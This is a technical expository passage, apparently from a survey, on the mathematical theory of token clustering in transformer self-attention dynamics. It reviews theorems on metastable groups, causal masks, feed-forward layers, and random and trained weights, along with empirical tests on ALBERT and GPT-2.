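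Chen and colleagues get around this for small β. They assume that the starting distribution has a square-integrable density and that the average token vector is not zero. If β is below some β₀, the Wasserstein distance to a single point is at most C₀e^(−t/100) after a time T₀. They describe this as the first explicit rate for attention from such a general start. But β₀, C₀ and T₀ all depend on the starting distribution, so the theorem doesn't give one value of β that is small enough for every input.

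They also show that some restriction on β is necessary. At β = 100, they start with a third of the mass in a narrow bump on the circle and the rest in another narrow bump on the opposite side. Each bump contracts to a point, and the two points stay apart because both bumps are symmetric about the line through their centres, which makes the final clusters exactly opposite each other. A slight asymmetry should let the clusters eventually merge, but at β = 100 the pull between nearly opposite clusters contains a factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the merger would take an extremely long time.

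### Equal angles, worked in full

If all pairs of tokens start with the same cosine ρ, their cosines stay equal to one another by symmetry, so a single equation describes the whole system. The natural example is tokens that start at right angles to one another, with ρ = 0.

Take two tokens xᵢ and xₖ. By symmetry, ρ changes at twice the rate due to the motion of xᵢ alone. Token j pulls xᵢ in the direction xⱼ − ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩xᵢ. The dot product of this direction with xₖ is 1 − ρ² if j = k, and ρ − ρ² for each of the n − 2 tokens other than i and k. Token i's pull on itself is zero. The total is

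(1 − ρ²) + (n − 2)(ρ − ρ²) = (1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

All these pulls have the same softmax weight, so in the normalised model

dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ)(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ)).

In the unnormalised model, n replaces the denominator.

Integrating this equation gives the time at which the tokens reach a given cosine. The table shows these times in the normalised model for 32 tokens that start at right angles to each other.

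| Common cosine ρ | Angle between tokens | Time at β = 1 | Time at β = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.8 | 139.7 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.8 | 174.7 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 2.9 | 176.4 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.1 | 177.6 |

At β = 9, the tokens spend nearly four fifths of the time closing the first six degrees of the angle between them. At the start, each token gives 99.6% of its attention to itself, compared with only 8% at β = 1, and a token's pull on itself doesn't move it on the sphere. Once the tokens are a little closer, their weights on each other grow, and the remaining angle closes quickly.

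The final approach takes about the same time in both columns. When ρ is close to 1, all the weights are close to 1/n and the last factor in the numerator is close to n, which leaves

d(1 − ρ)/dt ≈ −2(1 − ρ).

The final rate is therefore 2 for all β and n. This is far faster than the rate guaranteed for a general start in a hemisphere, because that guarantee must also cover the slow beginning.

In the unnormalised model the final rate is 2e^β, or about 16,000 at β = 9. A larger β also seems to speed up the whole process, since the tokens reach a cosine of 0.9 after 2.0 units of time at β = 1 and after 0.69 at β = 9. This is mostly a matter of units, because the kernel takes values up to e^β. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) divide the kernel by e^β in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, which changes the time at β = 9 from 0.69 to about 5,600. With that convention,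 a large β slows clustering in both models.

The equal-angle case is relevant in high dimensions because random vectors there are nearly at right angles. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that, for fixed n and β and a large enough dimension d, the cosines between random tokens stay close to ρ(t) with probability at least 1 − 2n²d^(−1/64). For 32 tokens, this bound is negative unless d exceeds about 10²¹², so it has no practical value by itself. But they also simulated the normalised model from 1,024 random starts with 32 tokens and recorded how often pairs reached a cosine of 0.999. With 1,024 dimensions, the clustering time closely followed the equal-angle prediction. With 8 dimensions, across a wide range of times and values of β, only some of the pairs had come together.

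### Groups that last almost forever

In that intermediate range, the tokens had split into groups. Tokens at equal angles to one another can't do this because they are all equally close, but randomly placed tokens in few dimensions have some neighbours closer than others. On the circle, Geshkovski and colleagues found that the tokens settled into two groups at β = 4 and three at β = 9, and that these groups lasted for some time.

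Such states are metastable. The proof by Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues covers tokens that start in well-separated groups, each inside a small cap on the sphere. Let α be the largest cosine between tokens in different caps, with some allowance for movement. Each group contracts to almost a point by a time T₁, and the groups then remain near their starting places until at least

T₂ = (ε/n) e^((1−α)β),

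where ε measures the size of the caps.

Suppose 32 tokens start in groups at right angles to one another, with every token within 8° of its group's centre. The theorem applies only if β is above about 23. At β = 40, it gives an upper bound of about 2,600 for T₁ and a lower bound of about 12 million for T₂. Between T₁ and T₂, tokens in the same group are less than a quarter of a degree apart. These are worst-case bounds, and the effect appears at much smaller β. In a simulation with five tokens on the circle at β = 4, two groups formed by about t = 9 and lasted until about t = 356.

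The long wait comes from the exponential kernel. A token's weight on another group, relative to its weight on its own group, contains the factor e^(−β(1−α)), where α is the cosine of the angle between the two groups. At β = 40 and an angle of 90°, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Once each group has contracted, the pulls inside it vanish and only these tiny pulls between groups remain. The slope of the energy is therefore exponentially small, even though the arrangement isn't a maximum.

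The stability analysis in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) shows that moving one token slightly sideways inside its group changes its cosines with its neighbours only to second order. The weights within the group therefore stay nearly equal.

The time the groups take to form is less settled. The bound on T₁ is of order β only if the caps are small, with ε of order 1/β. For wider caps it grows exponentially in β, and Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues think it is too pessimistic. In the normalised model, each token climbs a hill whose height is 1/β times the logarithm of the blurred token density. When that density is smooth, the slopes and hence the speeds are of order 1/β, which also suggests a time of order β.

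Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, study this stage through the backward heat equation from the previous section. A distribution made of several bumps sharpens until the narrowest bump collapses to a point, and then presumably the next one does. They simulated 10,000 tokens with three bumps at β = 10, and the clusters formed where the equation predicted. The theory is still incomplete, because the backward heat equation is extremely sensitive to small changes in its starting distribution, and they have no proof of what happens after the first bump collapses.

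Tokens don't usually start in separated groups, either. The separation condition rarely holds for many random tokens on the circle, yet they still form groups in simulations. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues suspect the right condition is a sufficiently high starting energy.

### Mergers, one pair at a time

The groups eventually merge, closest pairs first. A pair with cosine c needs a time of order e^(β(1−c)), so a small difference in angle makes a large difference in time. At β = 40, the timescale for a pair of groups 70° apart is about 550 times as long as for a pair 60° apart. For very large β, only the closest pair moves noticeably, along the shortest arc between its two members.

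Bruno and colleagues prove this in any dimension, up to just before the first merger. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues go further on the circle, but they modify the dynamics by replacing very close tokens with a single heavier one. For carefully chosen starting positions, the energy then rises in steps, staying level between mergers and jumping each time two groups merge, until a single cluster remains.

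If a network stops on one of the level stretches, its tokens still form several distinct groups. Rigollet considers this desirable, because a single cluster would leave no differences between tokens for later layers to use.

### How many groups?

Both available estimates put the number of groups at about √β, up to logarithmic factors. One starts with tokens spread almost evenly and asks which irregularities grow fastest. On the circle the calculation is short. Add a slight ripple with k peaks to an even distribution of infinitely many tokens. In the normalised model the ripple grows at the rate

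k² Iₖ(β) / (β I₀(β)),

where Iₖ is a modified Bessel function and measures how strongly the kernel responds to k peaks. The factor k² favours fine ripples, but the kernel blurs out any ripple finer than its own width. For large β the ratio Iₖ/I₀ is roughly e^(−k²/2β), and the fastest growth occurs at k ≈ √(2β).

For smaller β we can use the exact formula, which gives three peaks at β = 4 and four at β = 9. The simulations on the circle produced two groups at β = 4 and three at β = 9. They used finitely many randomly placed tokens, so a difference of one isn't surprising, and some groups may have merged early.

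The other estimate counts the peaks of the density that mean-shift would climb. Rigollet reports that for n tokens drawn from a Gaussian on the real line, the expected number of peaks is of order √(β log β) when n is large and β lies between nᶜ and n²⁻ᶜ for some small fixed c. Simulations suggest the same order holds on the circle, at least up to logarithmic factors. Neither calculation gives the number of groups for vectors with hundreds of entries.

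### Limiting shapes without normalisation

Before turning to the sphere, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues studied tokens that move freely in space under the same Q, K and V at every depth (*The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, 2023). The token vectors usually grow exponentially, so the theorems describe z = e^(−tV)x, a rescaling that removes the growth V would cause on its own.

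If V is the identity, each rescaled token moves towards a weighted average of the others, so the region they span can only shrink. It doesn't shrink to a point, because attention becomes so selective with depth that the outermost tokens stop influencing one another. The query-key products are computed from the original vectors, which makes them e²ᵗ times as large as the products of the rescaled vectors. This has the same effect as increasing β with depth, by a factor of 55 after two units of time.

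More generally, the limiting shape depends on the eigenvalues of V, which are the factors by which V stretches certain directions, its eigenvectors.

| Value matrix V | Condition on Q and K | Where the rescaled tokens end up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | QᵀK positive definite | On the boundary of a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces), or at the origin |
| One eigenvalue is positive and larger in size than all the others | ⟨Qφ, Kφ⟩ positive for its eigenvector φ | On at most three parallel hyperplanes |
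| The largest eigenvalue is positive and repeated, and V only stretches the directions that belong to it | QᵀK positive definite | On a polytope's boundary, or at the origin, in those directions, with no restriction in the others |
| Minus the identity | QᵀK = identity | At the origin, even without rescaling |

In simulations with V equal to the identity, the tokens almost always ended at the corners of the polytope, which had far fewer corners than there were tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues call the tokens at the corners leaders because they attract all the others. The researchers also prove that in one dimension, with V and QK positive, the entries of the attention matrix converge to zeros and ones, except possibly in one row. Typically, every token ends up attending to the leftmost or the rightmost token.

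The hyperplane result relies on an assumption that is closer to real weights. Some of ALBERT's value matrices have a leading eigenvalue of the required kind, as do about 14% of random 128 by 128 Gaussian matrices. But the result describes a much weaker form of clustering. A hyperplane fixes only one coordinate, so tokens with 512 coordinates could match in one and differ in the other 511.

### Hard attention and very large β

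As β goes to infinity, softmax gives all the weight to the best match. On the sphere with identity matrices, each token's best match is itself, so nothing moves. Some mathematicians therefore prevent tokens from attending to themselves in this limit, so that each token moves towards its nearest neighbour.

This rule differs from the large-β limit of the sphere model. In the earlier example with tokens at 0°, 30° and 120°, the hard rule moves the third token towards the second at full speed. With softmax, the pull on the third token contains a factor of e^(−β), compared with e^(−0.13β) for the other two, so the third has barely moved by the time the first two have nearly merged.

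Other weight matrices can produce fast motion even at very large β. Suppose there are infinitely many tokens, with some in every direction, and write B = QᵀK. A token at x then finds a match in exactly the direction of Bᵀx, so its velocity approaches

Pₓ V Bᵀx / |Bᵀx|.

This doesn't depend on where the other tokens are. Bruno and colleagues prove the limit for invertible Q, K and V, and show that the tokens collapse towards the subspace that belongs to the eigenvalue of VBᵀ with the largest real part. The tokens can keep rotating within that subspace if V contains a rotation.

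Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, add a rate for symmetric VBᵀ. They project the starting distribution onto the top eigenspace of VBᵀ and back to the sphere, and bound the distance between the result and the actual distribution by a sum of the form

√(log(β + 1)/β) · e^(Ct) + e^(−ct).

The first term accounts for β being finite and grows with depth, so the bound is useful only up to times of order log β. The second term shrinks as the tokens approach the subspace.

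Even then β has to be very large. The square root is 0.34 at β = 30, 0.08 at β = 1,000 and 0.01 at about β = 117,000. The bound is probably far from tight, though, because a simulation with 2,000 tokens showed the predicted concentration at β = 30. If Q, K and V are all the identity, the top eigenspace is the whole space, and the theorem implies only that the tokens hardly move during this early period, which is consistent with groups taking a time of order β to form.

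The tokens may later move to a different eigenspace. In one experiment by Alcalde and colleagues, V stretched one direction twice as much as the others. The tokens first gathered on the top eigenspace of VBᵀ, then moved to the top eigenspace of V alone. Alcalde and colleagues conjecture that this happens for some weight matrices but haven't proved it. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) proves that, with a causal mask, the eigenvalues of V alone don't determine where the clusters lie or how many survive.

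### What the theorems assume

All of these theorems concern a single attention head that uses the same matrices at every depth, with no feed-forward part. The global theorem on the sphere also requires weights close to the identity. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement slightly for the energy. They show that its only local maxima are still single points if V = QᵀK is symmetric, the three largest eigenvalues of V are equal and positive, and no eigenvalue is larger in absolute value. There is no reason to expect trained matrices to satisfy these conditions.

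The theorems about the final state also assume unlimited depth. If 32 tokens start at right angles to each other with β = 9, and each layer counts as one unit of time, they will still be 88° apart after 96 layers.

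## Does the clustering survive when the missing parts of a transformer are put back?

Tokens still tend to cluster in most models that restore a missing part, but often at more than one point. Each model below restores only one or two parts, so none of the results establishes what a complete transformer does.

### Skip connections and layer normalisation

The sphere models already include a skip connection, which adds each update to the old vector instead of replacing it. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) showed in *Attention is not all you need* that without one, attention alone quickly makes all the token vectors equal. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix with those vectors as its rows has rank one.

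Let r measure how far the rows are from being equal. For a single head, the proof shows that the next layer's r is at most cr³, where c depends on the size of the weights. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its softmax weights, so the attention weights of two tokens differ only by order r². Both tokens then take almost the same average of vectors that are about r apart, so their outputs differ by order r³. With c = 1 and r = 0.1, three layers reduce r to at most 10⁻²⁷. The bound is useful only if cr² is below 1, though Dong and colleagues saw collapse more widely in experiments.

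"Attention Is Not All You Need" argues that skip connections prevent the collapse because some paths through the network bypass every attention layer. It proves a much weaker claim, that some choices of weights avoid collapse, such as value matrices of zero, which switch attention off. The sphere models keep the skip connection, and their tokens still converge to a point when the value matrix V is the identity. A skip connection therefore slows the collapse, but whether it prevents collapse depends on the weights.

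Rank can also be a misleading measure of clustering. In the sphere models with V equal to the identity, each token's velocity is a weighted sum of the token vectors, so the motion multiplies the token matrix by an invertible matrix. The rank stays the same at every finite depth, even as all the tokens converge. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) reports a six-layer simulation in which the rank stays stable with skip connections and falls to one without them. This result doesn't settle whether the tokens also become more alike when skip connections are present.

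Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) studied attention without skip connections in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*. They proved that layer normalisation can make a difference, contrary to Dong and colleagues, who thought it made none because rescaling can't raise a matrix's rank. Without normalisation, and with bounded weights, tokens collapse exponentially under any mask that lets some token influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. The guaranteed rate is lower if that influence takes more layers to spread, and in their experiments a narrow sliding window slowed the collapse.

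With normalisation, tokens still collapse if the value matrices are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect) and no two tokens start more than 90° apart. Other value matrices can keep tokens apart. In one example, two tokens in the plane have a causal mask and equal attention weights, and the value matrix sends (a, b) to (a, wa + b). If w = 2 and the first token has settled at 90°, a second token that starts anywhere between 120° and 270° ends at 240°, 150° away from the first. The value matrix gives the second token a component that cancels the first token's pull, and normalisation maintains this balance at every layer.

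Wu and colleagues extend this to more tokens. Suitable weights give at least 2ᵏ equilibria of every possible rank k. In simulations, these equilibria attracted tokens only from fairly small regions, so a typical input might not reach a particular one.

### Feed-forward layers

Dong and colleagues found that a feed-forward part can slow rank collapse by stretching the differences between tokens, but their bound doesn't show that it stops the collapse. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, add a feed-forward part to the unnormalised sphere model. It gives a token at x the extra velocity

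u(x) = Pₓ Σⱼ ωⱼ σ(⟨aⱼ, x⟩) aⱼ,

where σ is the nonlinearity, and the vectors aⱼ and numbers ωⱼ are the same at every depth. Each neuron pushes tokens along the same direction aⱼ that it reads from. A real network has separate input and output directions, but this restriction makes u the slope of a fixed landscape on the sphere. The whole system then still follows the gradient of an energy, which is the attention energy plus the average height of the tokens on the landscape.

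When attention attracts, the energy is largest when all the tokens sit together at the landscape's highest point, but they may never get there. Suppose the landscape has two equal peaks at opposite points e and −e, made by two ReLU neurons with a = e and a = −e and the same positive ω, and half the tokens sit on each peak. If the clusters shift slightly from being exactly opposite, attention increases the misalignment at the rate e^(−β), while the feed-forward part reduces it at the rate ω. The clusters are therefore stable if ω is greater than e^(−β), which is 0.37 at β = 1 and about 0.0001 at β = 9. When β is large, even a very weak feed-forward part can permanently separate clusters that attention alone would eventually merge.

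Without a feed-forward part, tokens can spread evenly over the sphere when attention repels them. Álvarez-López and colleagues prove that a ReLU feed-forward part rules this out. On the circle, apart from a few special choices of weights, every stationary distribution consists of finitely many points. Roughly, this is because the force from attention varies too smoothly to cancel the kinked feed-forward force at every point of an arc. In higher dimensions, a stationary distribution covers none of the sphere's area. For smooth nonlinearities, it generally consists of finitely many points, with exceptions for some weights that may depend on the distribution.

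The feed-forward part can thus create clusters even if attention pushes tokens apart. But these clusters can't all merge. On the circle with large β, if an arc of 1/(2√β) radians contains more than one cluster, it can hold at most about 57% of the tokens in a stable arrangement. The theorem also assumes a limit on how steep the nonlinearity is.

### The causal mask

A causal mask lets earlier tokens influence later ones but not the reverse, so the energy argument fails. Suppose β = 0, the first token is at 0° on a circle, the second is at 90°, and 98 more are at 180°. The second token attends only to the first and itself, so it moves away from the other 98, and the energy defined for the unmasked model falls. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) point out that the masked system is not a mean-field gradient flow, so Łojasiewicz's theorem doesn't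 apply.

The mask does let us analyse the tokens one at a time. The first token moves independently, with velocity PₓVx, and usually approaches the directions that V stretches most. If V is the identity, the first token stays where it is and attracts the second. The second token's only other resting place is the opposite point, which is unstable. Once the earlier tokens have gathered, each later token is in the same situation.

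Karagodin and colleagues use this to prove that when V is the identity, all tokens converge to the first token's starting position from almost every initial configuration. The theorem holds for any Q, K and β, whereas earlier proofs of such convergence without a mask assumed that Q, K and V were multiples of the identity. The proof uses only that the attention weights are positive and vary smoothly, so it doesn't depend on the exponential. Near the end, though, distances between tokens shrink at a rate of only 1/2, compared with 1 without the mask, because the second token gives half its attention to itself.

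The mask doesn't prevent metastable groups either. In a simulation with 200 tokens on the circle at β = 64, seven clusters formed by t = 150 and lasted until at least t = 500. Karagodin and colleagues relate the cluster centres to Rényi's parking problem, in which cars arrive one by one and park at random wherever there is room. In their version, a token becomes a centre if it starts at least 4/√β from every earlier centre. At β = 64 that distance is 29°, so about nine randomly placed centres fit on the circle, and some of them later merge.

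They also conjectured that V alone determines the final arrangement. If V has distinct positive eigenvalues, every token should end at one of the two opposite poles that V stretches most. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) notes that simulations had shown two clusters with and without a mask. But *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* gives counterexamples, including a stable arrangement of three clusters at least 90° apart. The counterexamples remain stable when layers take steps of any size, so they don't depend on treating depth as continuous.

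For example, suppose there are two tokens in the plane, V doubles the horizontal component and leaves the vertical one unchanged, QᵀK is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 2, and the first token has settled at 0°. Beyond 90°, the second token's attention to itself moves it towards the pole at 180°, while the first token pulls it back. The second token's attention weight on the first rises from 0.14 at 110° to 0.40 at 160°, so the first token's pull is the stronger effect near 180° but the weaker one near 110°. If the second token starts anywhere between about 109° and 180°, it settles at 140°.

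*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* proves that if the largest eigenvalue of V is positive and repeated, every equilibrium except a single cluster is unstable. All tokens then converge to one point from almost every starting configuration if the number of tokens is at most the multiplicity of that eigenvalue, or if V acts differently on only one direction than on the rest.

### Position encodings

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, leave out normalisation and ask whether token vectors shrink to zero or grow without limit. They write W for the matrix in the query-key product and V for the value matrix, and define A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹. If W is positive definite and A is negative definite, all tokens converge to zero. This generalises the earlier result for W = I and V = −I. If V has only positive eigenvalues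 and the tokens start on the same side of a suitable plane through the origin, all tokens diverge.

In the absolute position encoding that Pham and colleagues analyse, every layer adds a vector pₗ to the token at position l before computing attention. Substituting a new variable for xₗ + pₗ recovers the equation without encodings, so the theorems carry over. In the convergent case, however, token l approaches −pₗ instead of zero, so tokens at different positions in the sequence stay apart.

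Pham and colleagues show in simulations that the distance-dependent term from a rotary encoding can turn convergence into divergence, but they don't prove when this happens. They also trained language models with A and W constrained to each case. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, test perplexity (lower is better) was 33.05 in the convergent case, 32.37 without constraints and 32.07 in the divergent case. The differences are small, but the order was the same for an image classifier.

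Divergence doesn't rule out clustering on the sphere. In simulations, the diverging tokens formed a few groups, with the tokens in each group moving in similar directions, and normalisation would turn each group into a cluster. Karagodin and colleagues' theorem for causal masking probably covers rotary encodings too, since these change only the attention weights and keep them positive. If so, rotary encodings can't prevent collapse when the mask is causal and V is the identity.

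### Random weights in every layer

For the stochastic limit described earlier, in which each layer has its own random value matrix, Fedorov and colleagues prove that two tokens either meet or end up at exactly opposite points. Meeting always has a positive probability. In d dimensions, with QᵀK equal to β times the identity, the opposite outcome has a positive probability only if

cosh(2β) > d − 2.

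The threshold for β is about 0.66 in 4 dimensions, 1.4 in 10, and 3.5 in 512. Without randomness, the two tokens would almost always meet.

Opposite tokens can stay opposite because they share a random matrix. If the tokens are x and −x, their attention averages are also opposite, so multiplying both by that matrix gives opposite updates. Independent noise for each token would break this symmetry.

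Fedorov and colleagues have no theorem for three or more tokens, but in simulations in 4 dimensions, opposite pairs also appeared in that case and lasted. For large β, the tokens clustered much faster than without noise, with no sign of the long-lived intermediate groups.

A first step towards trained networks is to combine a fixed identity value matrix with noise of size ε in the unnormalised model. Here the noise only multiplies each layer's update by a random number. With probability one, two tokens converge to the same point if ε² < 2e^(−β) and to opposite points if ε² > 2e^(−β). The critical ε falls from 0.52 at β = 2 to 0.016 at β = 9.

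Random feed-forward weights can have the opposite effect. In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) keep attention fixed and draw new feed-forward weights for each layer. Nearby tokens receive nearly the same random push, and over many layers these pushes bring them together. In a simulation with attention switched off, 64 tokens in 4 dimensions gathered into tight clusters. Agazzi and colleagues prove that the tokens converge exponentially to a single random point under conditions on the nonlinearity, the bias terms and the attention matrices, which can happen even if attention weakly repels the tokens from each other.

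The two results differ because matrix multiplication preserves the symmetry between x and −x, which most feed-forward layers break. A feed-forward layer with a tanh nonlinearity and no biases also preserves it, and in that case the tokens in Agazzi and colleagues' simulation gathered at two points as well. I therefore expect ordinary feed-forward layers to make opposite clusters less stable, but neither paper analyses a network with both kinds of randomness.

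Without attention, the final point depends on the random weights and not on the input, so a deep enough network would lose all information about its input. This loss can be very slow. With ReLU and no biases, small differences between tokens shrink at the rate 1/(2d). For d = 512, and with each layer counted as one unit of time, 96 layers would reduce them by only 9%. *Transforming Rank* (2026) finds that the second matrix of the feed-forward part keeps the vectors from collapsing onto one direction at initialisation. The slow shrinking fits with this finding, which comes from measurements on networks of finite depth.

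*Homogenized Transformers* (2026) instead draws the attention weights at random for every head and layer. The limit ranges from a deterministic flow to motion dominated by noise shared by all tokens, depending on how the size of the updates scales with depth. So whether random initial weights promote or prevent collapse depends on which weights are random and how large their effect is.

### What training changes

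All the models so far fix the weights in advance or draw them at random. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, let training choose the feed-forward weights. They keep a symmetric, attractive attention matrix fixed at every depth and add a little independent noise to each token. Training minimises

ℓ(μ_T) + (λ/2) ∫ |W_t|² dt,

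where ℓ is a loss that depends only on the final distribution of tokens, and W_t contains the feed-forward weights at depth t. The second term penalises large weights, as weight decay does.

The tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle ones, and can leave their clusters near the end. Attention produces the clusters without help from the feed-forward part. Counteracting it early takes larger weights and has little benefit, because attention would undo most of the change before the final layer. Reducing the loss with small weights therefore means leaving the tokens clustered for most of the depth and moving them just before the output.

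A one-dimensional example shows the timing. Let m be the distance from the clustered state, and suppose that attention shrinks it at rate 1 while the feed-forward part adds a force w:

dm/dt = −m + w.

If m starts at 0 and must reach 1 at t = 10, the solution with the smallest ∫w² dt is m(t) = sinh(t)/sinh(10). This m is only 0.007 at t = 5 and 0.37 at t = 9, so nearly two thirds of the movement happens in the last tenth of the depth.

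Isobe and colleagues prove a similar bound for their full model. For optimal weights and a sufficiently deep network, the energy is above its minimum by at most

C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t))),

which is tiny except near the two ends. (Their energy has the opposite sign to the one in earlier sections, so clustering lowers it.) Control theorists call this a turnpike result, after drivers who join a motorway near the start of a long journey and leave it near the destination. The upper bound allows an escape at the end but doesn't guarantee one. A separate theorem shows that a single step of gradient descent, starting from zero feed-forward weights and clustered tokens, can already produce an escape. Backpropagated gradients grow exponentially towards the last layer, so the first update is largest there.

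The assumptions for the turnpike bound are restrictive. The tokens must already be fairly clustered at the start, and the loss can't vary much compared with the penalty on the weights. The model has no causal mask, and training doesn't change attention. In the simulations, 64 tokens in two dimensions went through all three stages even without noise, but tokens that started at random positions on the circle did so only if they soon gathered near one of the two favoured points.

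"Escape" in this model means a rise in energy, which can happen without the tokens separating. In one experiment, the loss rewarded a different average direction, so a cluster could satisfy it by turning as a group. In another, the loss rewarded an output spread over several words, and the tokens spread out near the end. If a cluster already satisfies the loss, there may be no escape.

### Weights chosen freely at each layer

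If we can choose any weights at each depth, we can steer the tokens almost anywhere. In *Measure-to-measure interpolation using Transformers*, Geshkovski, Rigollet and Ruiz-Balet (2024) take N input and N target distributions on the sphere. In three or more dimensions, they construct one set of weights, varying with depth, that sends every input as close as we like to its target. All the inputs must leave some common point of the sphere uncovered, and so must all the targets. For each input, there must also be a map that carries it to its target. This last condition rules out splitting a single point into two, which a transformer can't do because identical tokens in one input always move together.

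The construction uses attention to separate inputs that overlap, because a feed-forward layer alone would move a token the same way whichever input it belonged to. With Q and K set to zero, attention depends only on the average token vector of each input. We can choose V to pick out a direction in which one input's average is zero and another's isn't. The first input then stays still, while the tokens of the other all move towards one end of that direction. Repeating this separates all the inputs.

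The next stage sets V to the identity so that each input's tokens cluster, as in the theorems of the previous section. Feed-forward layers then move the clusters to their targets. More complicated targets require splitting the inputs into smaller pieces first and running the separation step in reverse at the end. This construction uses clustering as a step that the network can switch on and off.

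If each target is a single point, the construction changes the weights on the order of dN times. For N = 1,000 inputs and vectors with d = 512 entries, that is about half a million changes, far more than the number of layers in any real model. Geshkovski and colleagues acknowledge that the construction probably uses more changes than necessary, so this count doesn't rule out a 100-layer network doing the same.

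A particle system whose forces can change at every step can do almost anything, so we can't predict clustering, or much else, just from the fact that a transformer can be described as one. The predictions in this and the previous section come from restrictions on the weights, such as using the same matrices at every depth, drawing them independently, or penalising their size. To apply a clustering theorem to a language model, we need evidence that the model's weights meet the theorem's restrictions, or measurements showing that its tokens behave as the theorem predicts anyway.

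| Part restored | Result | Main remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | Slows rank collapse; tokens still reach one point if V is the identity | Same simple weights at every depth |
| Layer normalisation | One point for orthogonal V and suitable starts; some other V keep tokens apart | No skip connection or feed-forward part |
| Feed-forward part | With attraction, one point has the highest energy but several clusters can be stable; with repulsion, separate clusters form | Fixed weights; each neuron reads and writes along one direction |
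| Causal mask | One point if V is the identity, for any Q and K; other V can give two, three or possibly more clusters | Fixed weights; no feed-forward part |
| Position encoding | Absolute encodings shift the end points; rotary encodings favour divergence in simulations | No normalisation or feed-forward part |
| Random value matrices | Two tokens meet or end up opposite each other | Fixed Q and K; theorem for two tokens only |
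| Random feed-forward weights | One random point, or two if the layer treats x and −x symmetrically | Fixed attention matrices; very large depth and width |
| Trained feed-forward part | Tokens cluster, stay clustered, and may escape near the end | Fixed symmetric attention; independent noise; clustered start |
| Freely chosen weights | Almost any set of targets is reachable | Possibly far more layers than real models have |

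## Do the tokens of trained models cluster as the theory says?

In trained models, some of the tokens in an input gather into small groups, but the tokens as a whole don't draw steadily together as they do in the sphere models. Models with random weights fit the theory better. The evidence on recent large models is harder to interpret because most studies measure clustering with cosines or ranks. One token with an unusually large norm, or a component that all tokens share, can change these measures even when the tokens don't cluster.

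### The ALBERT histograms

The best-known evidence comes from Geshkovski and colleagues, who ran a single random Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2 and plotted histograms of the cosines between all pairs of token vectors at various layers. The deeper the layer, the more pairs have a cosine near 1. Rigollet reprints the histograms for layers 0, 5, 30 and 48 as evidence that tokens cluster in trained transformers.

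ALBERT suits the theory unusually well because it uses the same weights in every layer, as most of the theorems assume. This also makes it easy to run past its intended depth by applying the same layer again. According to Hugging Face's model card for *ALBERT XLarge v1*, the model has 24 repeating layers, and version 2 differs in dropout rates, training data and training time. Layers 30 and 48 are therefore beyond the model's trained depth. Geshkovski and colleagues say that layer 24 is the last one and that they extended the model past it, but Rigollet's caption describes all four panels as layers of the pre-trained model.

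The original figure shows the number of near-identical pairs growing up to layer 24, the model's normal depth, so some clustering happens there, at least for the paragraph tested. The panel for layer 48 shows what happens if one keeps applying the layer beyond that depth. The theorems describe this continued application, but nobody uses the vectors from layer 48.

### Trained and random weights

Informal experiments posted on a web forum in July 2026 cover more models and texts. They used four sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of ALBERT, on eight texts of up to about 512 tokens and a control made of repeated full stops. The texts include a Wikipedia article, Python code and a passage of Camus in French. The experiments also tested GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base with random weights that had the same norms as the trained ones.

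They looked for clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions, leaves the rest unassigned and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. They also computed the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the token vectors span, and the energy from the earlier section, which is highest when all tokens coincide. The results for GPT-2 Large were as follows.

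| Measure | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a cosine above 0.9 | Most pairs by layer 5 | Far fewer, almost all within a cluster |
| Number of clusters | Somewhat below 35 | About 50 |
| Effective rank | Falls quickly | About 250 |
| Energy | Rises steadily | Falls over much of the depth, rises near the end |

About half the tokens belonged to a cluster in both cases, but the trained model had more clusters, with fewer tokens in each. The energy did not rise steadily in any trained model, on any text or at any β.

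ALBERT Base has 12 repeating layers, according to Hugging Face's *ALBERT release*, and its effective rank did not fall until after about 12 layers. By around layer 20 all the cosines were close to 1, at which point the model can only predict the same word or two at every position. ALBERT XLarge behaved similarly, and the energy of the trained ALBERT models was low near the depth used in training. This can be reconciled with the histograms, because some pairs can merge while the groups they belong to move apart.

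The paper concludes that the architecture pushes tokens together and that training produces weights that counteract this. The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. Neither trained nor random weights meet the conditions of the theorems about rising energy, so it is not surprising that energy falls with trained weights. The collapse with random weights might not come from attention, since random feed-forward layers can bring tokens together on their own, as the previous section described. ALBERT had no training signal at layer 20, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what the weights were doing at layer 10.

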